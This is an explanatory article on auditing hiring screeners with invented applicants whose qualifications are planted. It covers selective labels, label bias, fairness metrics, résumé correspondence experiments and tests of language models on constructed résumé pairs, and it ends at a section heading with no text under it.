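# Synthetic Job Applicants with Known Labels: How They Are Built, What Audits Can Learn from Them, and What Carries Over to Real Hiring

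## Why auditors invent applicants

A synthetic applicant is an invented job candidate. Researchers write these candidates by hand, assemble them by rule, or generate them with language models, the software behind chatbots. They use them to test screeners, which are people or systems that score, rank or select applicants. Because researchers invent the candidates, they can set some facts about them in advance, such as which of two candidates is better qualified. These facts are called planted labels, and researchers can count how often the screener's decisions match them.

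An audit of a screener tests whether it picks the better candidates and whether it treats groups of people alike. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) use two terms from psychological testing for these properties in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. A screener has criterion validity if job-relevant qualifications change its decisions, and discriminant validity if irrelevant facts, such as race or an unrelated hobby, do not. A screener can have one without the other. For example, a screener that picked names at random would treat men and women alike but choose candidates no better than chance.

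If a screener accepts 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, it may be discriminating against women, or the men in this pool may have more of the experience the job needs. To tell which, the auditor has to know whether each applicant was qualified.

Outsiders rarely see an employer's own files. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, attribute this to corporate secrecy and privacy rules. They also simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, and found that trimming and anonymising data before release can sharply raise the error in even simple comparisons between groups. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes two audits of hiring software with different levels of access. An auditor engaged by the vendor HireVue read the documentation of one assessment but never analysed the company's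 data or models. Researchers from Northeastern University got data and source code from another vendor, Pymetrics, but still generated synthetic data to stress-test the code.

### Selective labels

Even with full access to a firm's records, an auditor could not tell how many of a screener's choices were good. For example, a firm's recruiters might hire 200 of 1,000 applicants and find a year later that 140 are doing the job well and 60 are not. The firm doesn't know how the other 800 would have done, because nobody saw them work. An auditor then runs a vendor's automated screener over the same 1,000 applications. It also selects 200, of whom the recruiters had hired 80 and rejected 120. Of the 80, 64 turned out well, but the auditor has no results for the 120.

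That 80%, against 70% for the recruiters, covers only the 80 people whom both the recruiters and the screener picked. If all of the screener's other 120 picks would have done well, 184 of its 200 picks are good (92%). If none would have, 64 are (32%). The firm's records are consistent with any figure in that range.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem while consulting for a small-loans company. He could check the software where it was stricter than the loan officers, because they had made the loans and repayment data existed, but not where it was more lenient, because no loans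 had been made.

The same asymmetry holds in the hiring example. The screener would have rejected 120 people whom the firm hired, and the firm knows that 76 of them did well and 44 did badly. If every wrong rejection and every wrong acceptance counts as one mistake, the screener makes 32 more mistakes than the recruiters on these people. The firm doesn't know how the 120 people whom only the screener would have accepted would have done (D'Amour calls such cases the ambiguous set). On them, the screener could make anywhere from 120 fewer mistakes than the recruiters to 120 more. Over the whole pool, the range is therefore from 88 fewer to 152 more. As a fraction of the pool, the width of that range depends only on the share of applicants in the ambiguous set, so a firm with 100,000 applicants and the same proportions would be just as uncertain.

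The recruiters' own record is no clearer. Anywhere from none to all of the 800 applicants they rejected may have been able workers, so they found between 15% and 100% of the able applicants.

Real hiring data are thinner than this. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company between 2016 and 2019. The company rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and nine in ten interviews led to no hire. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the models' training data, 296 (about 0.6%) had a performance rating.

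Adding assumptions narrows the range. Li and colleagues assumed that rejected applicants would have fared like interviewed applicants with similar recorded characteristics. They then estimated that the firm would hire 32% of the people chosen by a conventional prediction model, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose to interview. The assumption is plausible at this company, where recruiters saw little beyond the recorded fields and never met the applicants, but much less so where a recruiter has read a cover letter or made a phone call. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the general case, in which the human decision-maker may know things the file omits. Without an assumption of this kind, the data only partly determine how an algorithm compares with the human.

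Testing only on accepted applicants is also unreliable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers found that testing lending algorithms on approved borrowers systematically misstates both accuracy and fairness for the full population of applicants.

### Label bias

Li and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty in their study. With so few performance ratings, they had to define a good applicant as one the firm would hire after an interview. If the firm's interviewers undervalue some group, that definition undervalues it too.

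This is label bias, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest. Its examples are arrests used as a proxy for crimes and medical spending used as a proxy for medical need. In hiring, the usual proxy is the manager's review. Brookings points out that a good review or a high salary may partly reflect past workplace biases as well as skill.

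Suppose 50 of the 200 hires belong to a minority group, and 35 of the 50 do well, the same 70% as among everyone else. Their managers wrongly record ten of those 35 as failures, so the file shows a success rate of 50% for the minority and 70% for the rest. An auditor who scores screeners against that file will give a higher score to one that underrates the minority, and could not detect the problem from the file. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, a paper on the same problem in medicine, calls label biases fundamentally unobservable in purely observational data, because a gap between groups could come from biased labels or from a real difference.

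Giving a model more data about each person can make it worse at predicting the outcome of interest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. It takes fewer offences to build up a given record there, so that person has probably offended less. A model that includes the district will still correctly predict more future arrests for that person. Adding the district therefore improves the prediction of arrests but can worsen the prediction of crime. This would not happen if the errors in the label were purely random. So a screener's success at predicting manager reviews is weak evidence that it finds good workers, unless the auditor has independent reason to trust the reviews.

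### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Auditors use "ground truth" for whatever they score a screener against, which can be any of three quite different things.

A recorded outcome is an event that someone wrote down, such as a hire, a rating or a promotion. It is missing for applicants the firm rejected and may be biased for those it hired. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, add that the decision itself can change the outcome. An employee who gets a good mentor may do well partly for that reason, so the rating measures the job as well as the applicant. They recommend a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare, which is to imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what would still worry you. The remaining worries are usually about the record itself.

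A human judgement is a recruiter's or expert's opinion of an application. Auditors can collect one for every applicant, hired or not, so selective labels are no obstacle. But raters disagree with one another, and when they do agree they may share a prejudice. Castleman and colleagues reject past ratings and past hires as benchmarks for this reason. Li and colleagues provide supporting evidence. Among interviewed applicants, they found almost no relationship between how well applicants fit the recruiters' selection pattern and whether the firm hired them, and if anything the relationship was negative. This evidence comes from one company and one kind of job, but it is a reason not to treat a recruiter's choice as the right answer.

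When a designer builds a label into a synthetic applicant, the label is true by construction and doesn't depend on anyone's career or opinion. Castleman and colleagues give an exact rule for this, which divides everything in a résumé into attributes relevant to the job and attributes irrelevant to it. If candidate A has every relevant attribute that B has, and at least one more, A is better. If the two have the same relevant attributes, they are equal, whatever their names or hobbies.

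Such a label can still be wrong. The generated text may not match the intended design. When Castleman and colleagues read 80 of their generated pairs by hand, they removed four for minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary at the top. The designer may also have misjudged what is relevant, since an employer might not care about the extra qualification, or might worry that an applicant who has it will soon leave. The rule also doesn't cover most of the choices recruiters find hard. If A has the better degree and B has the longer experience, neither has everything the other has, so the rule provides no label. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat success on their test as necessary for a screener to be valid, but not sufficient to prove that it is.

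Guerdan and colleagues worry more generally that researchers often design synthetic test data to show the problem their method solves, and that a good result leads to overconfidence if real conditions differ.

### External validity

Whether a result also holds under real conditions is a question of external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* quotes the standard definition: "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes." For invented applicants, each of these four kinds of variation raises a separate question.

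- Are the applicants like real ones? A test pool may be half qualified when the real vacancy attracts one suitable person in twenty.
- Are the documents? Generated résumés may be tidier, more complete and more alike than the ones people send in.
- Is the decision task? Choosing the better of two résumés is a different job from cutting 200 down to ten.
- Is the outcome? A score out of ten is not an invitation to interview, and an invitation is not good work two years later.

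A result can also carry over in direction but not in size. A screener that favours one group by ten points on invented résumés may favour the same group by only two points on real ones.

Running a bigger test does not answer these questions. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows why. It uses results from small-loan experiments in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and describes each country's lending conditions with nine terms. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine effects remain undetermined. Adding borrowers in each country would make that country's result more precise but would not add any comparisons.

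They also work through a toy case with two sites, which is easy to adapt to hiring. Suppose a screener favours one group by 2 points on short, tidy résumés and by 8 points on long, messy ones. Length and messiness together add 6 points. If their effects are additive, the gap on long, tidy résumés is 2 points plus the effect of length, which the data do not determine. An auditor willing to assume that neither feature changes the gap by more than 5 points can conclude that length adds between 1 and 5 points, so the gap is between 3 and 7. Without some such limit, the auditor cannot bound the gap. More résumés of the same two kinds would not narrow the range, but a modest batch of long, tidy ones would let the auditor measure the gap directly.

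### The measures

The selection rate is the share of applicants a screener accepts. If the screener accepts 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the rates are 30% and 24%. In tests where the screener must choose one applicant from each equally qualified pair, a group's selection rate is the share of pairs in which the screener chooses its member, and it should be close to 50%.

The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the screener accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. If 40 people in a pool of 100 are qualified, a screener that accepts 30 of the 40 and 6 of the other 60 has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 10%. Auditors often compare these rates between groups. Zaccour and colleagues recall that journalists at ProPublica used this comparison to first reveal racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that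 scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

The share of a screener's picks who are qualified depends a good deal on prevalence, the share of the pool that is truly qualified. In the pool just described, prevalence is 40%, and 30 of the screener's 36 picks (83%) are qualified. If the same screener, with unchanged error rates, screens 1,000 applicants of whom 100 are qualified, it accepts 75 qualified people and 90 unqualified ones, so only 45% of its picks are qualified.

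Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* applicants without ties it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an applicant's two ranks. If the planted order of five applicants is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the screener ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

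Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two recruiters who each accept half of 100 résumés would agree on about 50 by chance, so if they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each accepts 90 of the 100, chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is zero if they agree on 82 résumés.

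The last measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), measures how well a ranking puts the best applicants first. It divides each applicant's merit score by the base-2 logarithm of one more than their rank, so that merit counts for less further down, and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the total for the ideal order. For three applicants with merits of 3, 2 and 1, the ideal order scores 1. Swapping the bottom two gives 0.97, and swapping the top two gives 0.92. Reversing the whole order still gives 0.79, so a poor ranking of a short list can have a high nDCG.

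## Fictitious applications sent to real employers

The oldest way to use invented applicants is to send their applications to real employers and count the replies. Social scientists call this a correspondence study. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke published one in Britain in 1970, comparing immigrants with white British applicants. The screener is whoever handles a firm's applications, and nobody at the firm knows about the test.

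American researchers more often sent people to apply in person. They trained Black and white testers to behave alike, gave them similar résumés and counted how often each got the job. But the testers in a pair were never quite alike, they knew what the study was for, and the cost kept the number of pairs small. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reprints results that suggest how much the findings could depend on which pair was sent. In 10 of one Denver pair's 53 attempts, only one tester got the job, and it was always the Black tester. In 5 of another pair's 18 attempts, only one tester got the job, and it was always the white tester.

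### The Boston and Chicago experiment

Using applicants who exist only on paper avoids most of these problems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 advertisements in the Sunday *Boston Globe* and *Chicago Tribune* between July 2001 and May 2002. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service.

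Bertrand and Mullainathan began with real résumés from two job-search websites and removed the names and contact details. They used their own judgement to sort the résumés into a better and a weaker group, based on experience, employment gaps and skills. They widened the difference by adding features such as volunteering, honours or a certificate to the better résumés, but never all of them at once, because an overqualified applicant might put employers off. Then they replaced the schools and employers on Boston résumés with ones in Chicago, and vice versa, so that the résumés no longer described real people.

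Bertrand and Mullainathan used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to pick first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the birth records but many people did not take to be African-American.

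The researchers answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose one résumé in each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. Each combination of race, sex, city and quality had its own voicemail number, so the researchers could tell which applicants an employer had called.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

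The planted label in this experiment is equal written qualifications. Names were assigned at random, so the two groups had nearly the same average experience (7.86 and 7.83 years) and the same share of college degrees (72%). But the label holds only on average. The two better résumés sent to each employer described different careers, so they were not what auditors call a matched pair, meaning two applications with equal qualifications that differ only in a signal of group membership. An employer who called Emily and not Lakisha may have preferred Emily's last job, so the experiment is good evidence about these employers as a group but almost none about any one of them.

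Fictitious applications also provide no evidence about who would have done the job well, because the applicants don't exist. Résumé quality is a planted label too, but a less certain one, because it rests on the researchers' opinion of what employers want.

### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

A high rate of equal treatment in these studies mostly reflects how rarely anyone gets a job offer or a callback. Heckman thought the studies with live testers showed little discrimination. In Chicago, the Black and the white tester got the same result in 86% of 197 attempts, but neither got the job in 147 of the 197. In the other 50, only the white tester got it 19 times and only the Black tester 9 times. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results show a similar pattern. Employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of cases, mainly because 83% called nobody. Of the 220 that called someone, 111 favoured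 white names and 46 favoured Black ones.

His more serious objection, which he developed with Peter Siegelman, applies even to a perfectly run correspondence study. Suppose an employer calls an applicant back when

*x* + *e* > *c*

where *x* is the quality of the written application, *e* is everything relevant that the application leaves out, and *c* is the employer's bar. The researcher gives both groups the same *x*. The employer applies the same *c* to both. Let *e* follow a normal distribution that averages zero in each group, so that neither group is better than the other. The only difference is in how widely *e* varies, which its standard deviation σ measures. The callback rate is then

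Φ((*x* − *c*)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

Now set the bar at 1, and let σ be 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other.

| Written quality *x* | Callback rate, σ = 1 | Callback rate, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |

A researcher who sends weak résumés will conclude that employers discriminate against the group in which *e*, the qualities a résumé doesn't show, varies less. An applicant with a weak résumé succeeds only if these other qualities are unusually good, which is more common in the group where *e* varies more. Sending strong résumés to the same employers will lead to the opposite conclusion, because an applicant with a strong résumé fails only if the other qualities are unusually bad, which is also more common where *e* varies more.

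A small difference in the spread of *e* can produce a meaningful gap in callback rates. If all of Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés had been of the same quality, a 17% greater variation in *e* among White applicants than among Black ones would produce their two callback rates in this model, with no penalty for a Black name.

One step in the argument is less natural for paper applicants than for live ones, because an employer who sees only a résumé does not observe *e* either. Employers with the same standard should therefore all make the same choice. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) suggests two ways to restore variation to the model. Firms may differ in how much they value the unseen qualities, or employers' guesses about each applicant's unseen qualities may vary as widely as those qualities do within the applicant's group.

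Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour counts as discrimination. Neumark separates it from ordinary discrimination, partly because he knows of no legal writing that treats beliefs about how much a group's members vary as discriminatory. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) argue in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* that an employer who lets perceived race influence a callback, whatever the reason, has treated people differently by race and nominally violated the US Civil Rights Act.

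On that view, the basic finding still holds, since the names did change employers' decisions about these résumés. But the objection limits what anyone can infer about other résumés, because even the direction of the gap in the table depends on a choice the researcher made.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to vary résumé quality within the study. In the table, raising *x* from 0 to 2 moves the first group from 16% to 84%, or from −1 to +1 in *z*, and the second from 25% to 75%, or from −0.67 to +0.67. The first group's *z* changes 1.5 times as much, so *e* must vary 1.5 times as much in the second group. The auditor can then calculate each group's bar from *c* = *x* − σ*z*. It is 1 for both, so the apparent discrimination disappears. The same calculation would also detect real discrimination, such as a bar of 1.2 for the second group.

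Few correspondence studies contain the data for this, because researchers usually try to make all their applicants equally good, but Bertrand and Mullainathan's does. Neumark fitted their data with a heteroskedastic probit, a statistical version of the model above that lets σ differ between groups. He estimated that *e* varied 15% to 37% more among Black applicants, whereas it would have to vary less among them to explain the gap away. The correction raised the estimated penalty for a Black name from 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, depending on the sample and control variables.

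These figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and Neumark could not rule out that the spreads were equal. When he kept only the résumé features that best fitted his method, the estimates were somewhat larger, at 7.7 to 9.0 points. So the correction gives no reason to think the original finding was spurious, but it doesn't establish that the true penalty was much larger.

Unlike the original comparison, the method must assume that a given qualification adds the same amount to an applicant's perceived ability in both groups. Neumark notes that this can fail if white applicants attended better schools, so that each year of schooling counts for more, or if employers discriminate only against highly educated Black applicants. The assumption can be partly tested, because if only the spread differs, every qualification should lose the same proportion of its effect in the group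 with the wider spread. The Boston and Chicago data passed this test.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data would probably also pass if Bertrand and Mullainathan's suggested explanation were true. They suspect that some employers with hundreds of résumés to read stop reading when they reach a Black name. Every qualification further down the page would then count for less, by roughly the same proportion. An analyst using the correction would mistake this for a wider spread in *e*. Neumark accepts that the test can't exclude such cases, though he thinks them unlikely when a study varies many qualifications. When he deliberately broke the assumption in one simulated case, the corrected estimate had the right sign but the wrong size.

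Neumark later applied the method with Judith Rich to ten studies that had the necessary data, six on jobs and four on rented housing. The housing results held up. In the job studies, as Neumark and Rich (2019) report in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the job results, in percentage points, were these:

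| Country and group | Usual estimate | Corrected estimate (standard error) | Spread of *e* relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Turkish names | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Sweden, Middle Eastern names | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Cyprus, gay men | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Malaysia, Malay compared with Chinese | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Canada, Chinese names | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
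| Canada, Pakistani names | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| United States, Black names | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

"Just over half" overstates the problem for the older studies. The Pakistani estimate hardly changed, but it lost significance because the correction has to estimate more from the same data, which raised the standard error from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The Malaysian result is hard to believe because it requires employers to think that Malay applicants vary only about a ninth as much as Chinese applicants in everything a résumé omits. A failure of the equal-effects assumption seems more likely. The Belgian case is a better warning, since a modest and plausible-looking gap disappeared after the correction.

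Neumark and Rich also argue that unequal spread has an effect only because the résumés sent cover a narrow range of quality, and that the effect would disappear if the invented applicants matched the real ones. In the simple model, this is true only if the bar is at the level of the average applicant. If written quality among real applicants averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the bar stays at 1, the callback rates are 24% and 29%. This gap is smaller than the 9 points at *x* = 0, but it would exist among real applicants too. A realistic range of résumés is still the better design, and Neumark and two colleagues later built variation in quality into a large field experiment on age discrimination.

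### What a name signals

These applications use first names to signal race, but an employer who reads "Latoya" might also infer a poor family and react to the poverty. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this using the education of mothers who had given their babies each name. If employers were reacting to class, names given by better-educated mothers should get more callbacks within each racial group. The Spearman correlations between mothers' education and callbacks were negative for all four combinations of race and sex, ranging from −0.03 to −0.60, and none was statistically significant. An address in a better neighbourhood also helped applicants with Black names no more than those with White names, although it might have helped them more if it had offset an assumption of poverty.

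This is weak evidence that class played no part. Each correlation is based on eight or nine names, and each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés. The names also exaggerate the difference in background between the groups. Among girls born in Massachusetts in the period, 84% of White girls and 70% of Black girls had mothers who had finished high school, a gap of 14 points. For the female names in the experiment, the figures were 92% and 61%, a gap of 31 points.

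Kline and colleagues had far more data. They used 19 first names for each race and sex, and they could not reject the hypothesis that all the names within a group did equally well. They conclude that the names mainly convey race and sex. That is a reasonable reading, but a comparison within one race can't detect an assumption that employers make about every distinctively Black name. If employers associate all such names with poverty, for example, Kenya and Latonya will do equally badly.

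Bertrand and Mullainathan note that their results may not hold for the average African-American, whose name may be less distinctive. The Black names they used covered about 7% of Black girls and about 3% of Black boys born in Massachusetts in the late 1970s. Some employers may also not have noticed the name or recognised it as a sign of race. The size of the gap therefore measures the effect of these names and is at best a rough guide to the effect of race.

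### Differences between employers

Heckman also objected that such studies describe the average firm. If a few firms discriminate heavily and the rest not at all, Black workers may be able to avoid much of the harm by applying elsewhere, and the average will be misleading. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not look into this because they had sent most employers only four résumés.

For their experiment, Kline and colleagues chose 108 large US companies, nearly all in the Fortune 500 or owned by a firm that is, and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, with every job in a different county. They planned to send eight applications for each job, in four pairs, each pair having one Black and one White name. Software randomly assigned the other details, including work history, age and whether the applicant had an associate degree. They sent 83,643 applications over 13 months, not counting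 a break for the COVID-19 pandemic.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. With controls, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. In Boston and Chicago, the gap was not much larger in points (3.2), but it was 50% of the Black contact rate. Much of the difference between 9% and 50% arises because contact rates were nearly three times as high as in Boston and Chicago. Kline and colleagues add that very large employers may also be less biased.

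The gap varied a good deal between companies. After removing variation due to chance, the estimated standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Industry explained about half of the differences between companies, while geography explained little.

Men and women had equal contact rates overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men's and women's contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. An auditor who pooled all 108 companies would have found no sex discrimination.

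Identifying which particular companies discriminate is harder. With about 1,000 applications to each, the gap at a single company has a standard error of very roughly 2.7 points if the applications are independent, which is larger than the average gap. Kline and colleagues used a statistical method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. It flagged 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants, and at least 22 of those flags should be correct. These companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. Only one company met the same standard for discriminating against men, and none met it for discriminating against women.

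### Jobs and channels out of reach

The 83,643 applications covered only a small part of the labour market. To be included, a company had to post many entry-level jobs across the country, on a website that the researchers' methods could handle. Some companies left the sample midway when they added new technical barriers. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study was similarly limited, because they skipped any advertisement that asked applicants to telephone or appear in person and used male names almost only for sales jobs.

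Neither study could cover jobs that people find through friends and former colleagues, because invented applicants have no such contacts. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that including these jobs could change the results if Black workers rely more on such contacts, or if the employers who hire through them discriminate less. Both studies covered clerical, sales and entry-level work, so they provide little evidence about senior posts, where an employer may check a candidate's record before making contact. Researchers can test screening software in bulk more easily when they can run it directly, as in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), where language models scored 361,000 fictitious résumés.

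These experiments also measure only what happens before an interview, since a fictitious applicant can't attend one. Kline and colleagues warn that their method may miss bias that appears only at later stages, or only among applicants with better or worse qualifications than the fictitious ones. Some companies required a personality test or other assessment, and the researchers filled in answers that were sure to pass. The experiment therefore could not have detected whether the test itself rejected more real applicants from one group than from another.

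## Résumé pairs in which one candidate is better by construction

Bertrand and Mullainathan relied on their own sense of what employers want when they sorted résumés into better and weaker ones. Castleman and colleagues instead start with an invented applicant who meets a job advert's requirements, then add or remove some of the qualifications the advert lists. They use the resulting pairs to test general-purpose language models, which they suspect many smaller employers use for screening without adapting them to the task. An auditor can run thousands of pairs through such a model, and can build new pairs from new adverts so that no model does well merely because the test résumés were in its training data.

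### The two axioms

Castleman and colleagues define the planted label with two axioms about R(*a*), the set of applicant *a*'s relevant qualifications. A valid screener prefers *a* to *b* when R(*a*) ⊃ R(*b*) and treats them as equals when R(*a*) = R(*b*).

With this approach, nobody has to decide how much each qualification is worth. Suppose one employer gives ten points for a degree and one for a year's experience, and another does the reverse. They will disagree about many applicants, but if candidate *a* has everything candidate *b* has plus a degree, both will score *a* higher.

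### From advert to résumé pair

One published example uses an advert for a product manager in localisation, the work of adapting a product for other languages and countries. A language model first lists the advert's required and preferred qualifications, which together count as the relevant qualifications.

The model then writes a base résumé with all the required qualifications and no others. It must fit on one page, list one or two past jobs, and use placeholders for the names of the candidate, employers and schools. In the example, the base applicant has three years' experience running localisation projects, a business degree and a certificate in Scrum, a method of organising software work.

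Next, the model either removes *k* randomly chosen required qualifications to make a weaker applicant or adds *k* preferred ones to make a stronger applicant, where *k* is 1, 2 or 3. In the localisation example, it adds two: a degree in a related field such as computer science, and experience with automation and AI tools. It changes the business degree to a computer science degree and writes a new bullet point about using AI to speed up translation.

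For equal pairs, the model rewords the base résumé without changing its qualifications, and the researchers mark each copy as coming from a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They do this with either a name or a line about an award or professional organization, such as "Chair, Black Women in Computer Science Initiative".

The screener sees the advert and both résumés, which appear in random order. It must justify its choice in a sentence or two and then answer "first", "second" or "abstain". It is told to abstain if the two applicants are equally qualified, and not to favour the first just because it comes first. Randomising the order is a sensible precaution, because when *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reused the method on 14 Indian job descriptions, all four of the newer models it tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second.

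The localisation pair also shows how hard it is to add one qualification without losing another. The base résumé has a bullet point about overseeing several vendors, with their service agreements and budgets. The "stronger" résumé replaces it with the point about AI and no longer mentions service agreements or budgets. An employer who cares about either could reasonably prefer the base applicant. The model had to keep each variant within 10% of the base résumé's length, which probably makes such swaps more likely.

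### How the scoring works

Castleman and colleagues score unequal and equal pairs separately:

- Criterion validity = (unequal pairs where the screener picks the better applicant) ÷ (all unequal pairs)
- Unjustified abstention = (unequal pairs where the screener abstains) ÷ (unequal pairs where it fails to pick the better applicant)
- Discriminant validity = (equal pairs where the screener abstains) ÷ (all equal pairs)

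If a screener is given 100 unequal pairs, picks the better applicant in 80, abstains in 15 and picks the worse one in 5, its criterion validity is 0.80 and its unjustified abstention is 15/20, or 0.75.

Neither validity score means much without the other. A screener that always abstains has a perfect discriminant validity of 1 but a criterion validity of 0. A screener that never abstains and picks at random has a discriminant validity of 0 and a criterion validity of 0.5.

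### Results on unequal pairs

The researchers collected 186 adverts for 25 job titles from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform. Most were for technology and sales jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each generated résumé variants, in case a screener's score depended on which model wrote the résumé. Nine models judged the resulting 2,361 unequal and 4,448 equal pairs. The table gives each model's criterion validity, first on the résumés that Claude wrote and then on Gemini's.

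| Model tested | Claude's, *k* = 1 | Claude's, *k* = 2 | Claude's, *k* = 3 | Gemini's, *k* = 1 | Gemini's, *k* = 2 | Gemini's, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
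| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies are already withdrawing them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 15 June 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4, a month before Castleman and colleagues published their paper in the conference proceedings. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. The scores record what models could do in 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones, but anyone can rerun the method on a newer model.

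Averaged over all nine models, criterion validity rises from 0.73 when the applicants differ by one qualification to 0.88 for two and 0.93 for three. Each score is probably based on a few hundred pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.02, so small differences between models, such as the one between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mean little.

Which model wrote the résumés matters more. No screener scored higher on Claude's résumés than on Gemini's, and GPT-4o mini's scores on the two sets differ by 16 points at *k* = 2. Castleman and colleagues don't explain this, but Claude may have made subtler changes. An auditor who had used only one of these models to write the résumés would have reported noticeably different scores for the weaker screeners, depending on which one they chose.

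For eight of the nine models, at least 84% of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions, and the median was 93%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, with 35%. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.1 8B picked the better applicant in 74% of pairs and the worse one in about 14%, while Llama 3.3 70B picked the better applicant in 72% and the worse one in only about 2%. When Llama 3.3 70B chose an applicant, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the smaller model. An employer who has a person review every abstention would much prefer Llama 3.3 70B, although its criterion validity is lower.

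Castleman and colleagues think models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, since abstaining does less harm than rejecting the better applicant. Abstaining is less harmful only if someone reviews the abstentions. If the software has to produce a shortlist by itself, an arbitrary factor, such as who applied first, will probably decide those cases.

Which model looks best also depends on how much weight each kind of pair gets. On the software jobs, Gemma had a criterion validity of 0.96 but a discriminant validity of only 0.37, because it usually chose someone even when the applicants were equal. Llama 3.3 70B had a criterion validity of 0.72 and a discriminant validity of 0.96. If half the pairs an employer meets are equal, Llama gives the right answer 84% of the time and Gemma 67%. Gemma does better only if more than about 71% of pairs are unequal. Employers can't learn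 that share from the test, because the researchers decided how many pairs of each kind to build.

### Equal pairs and group signals

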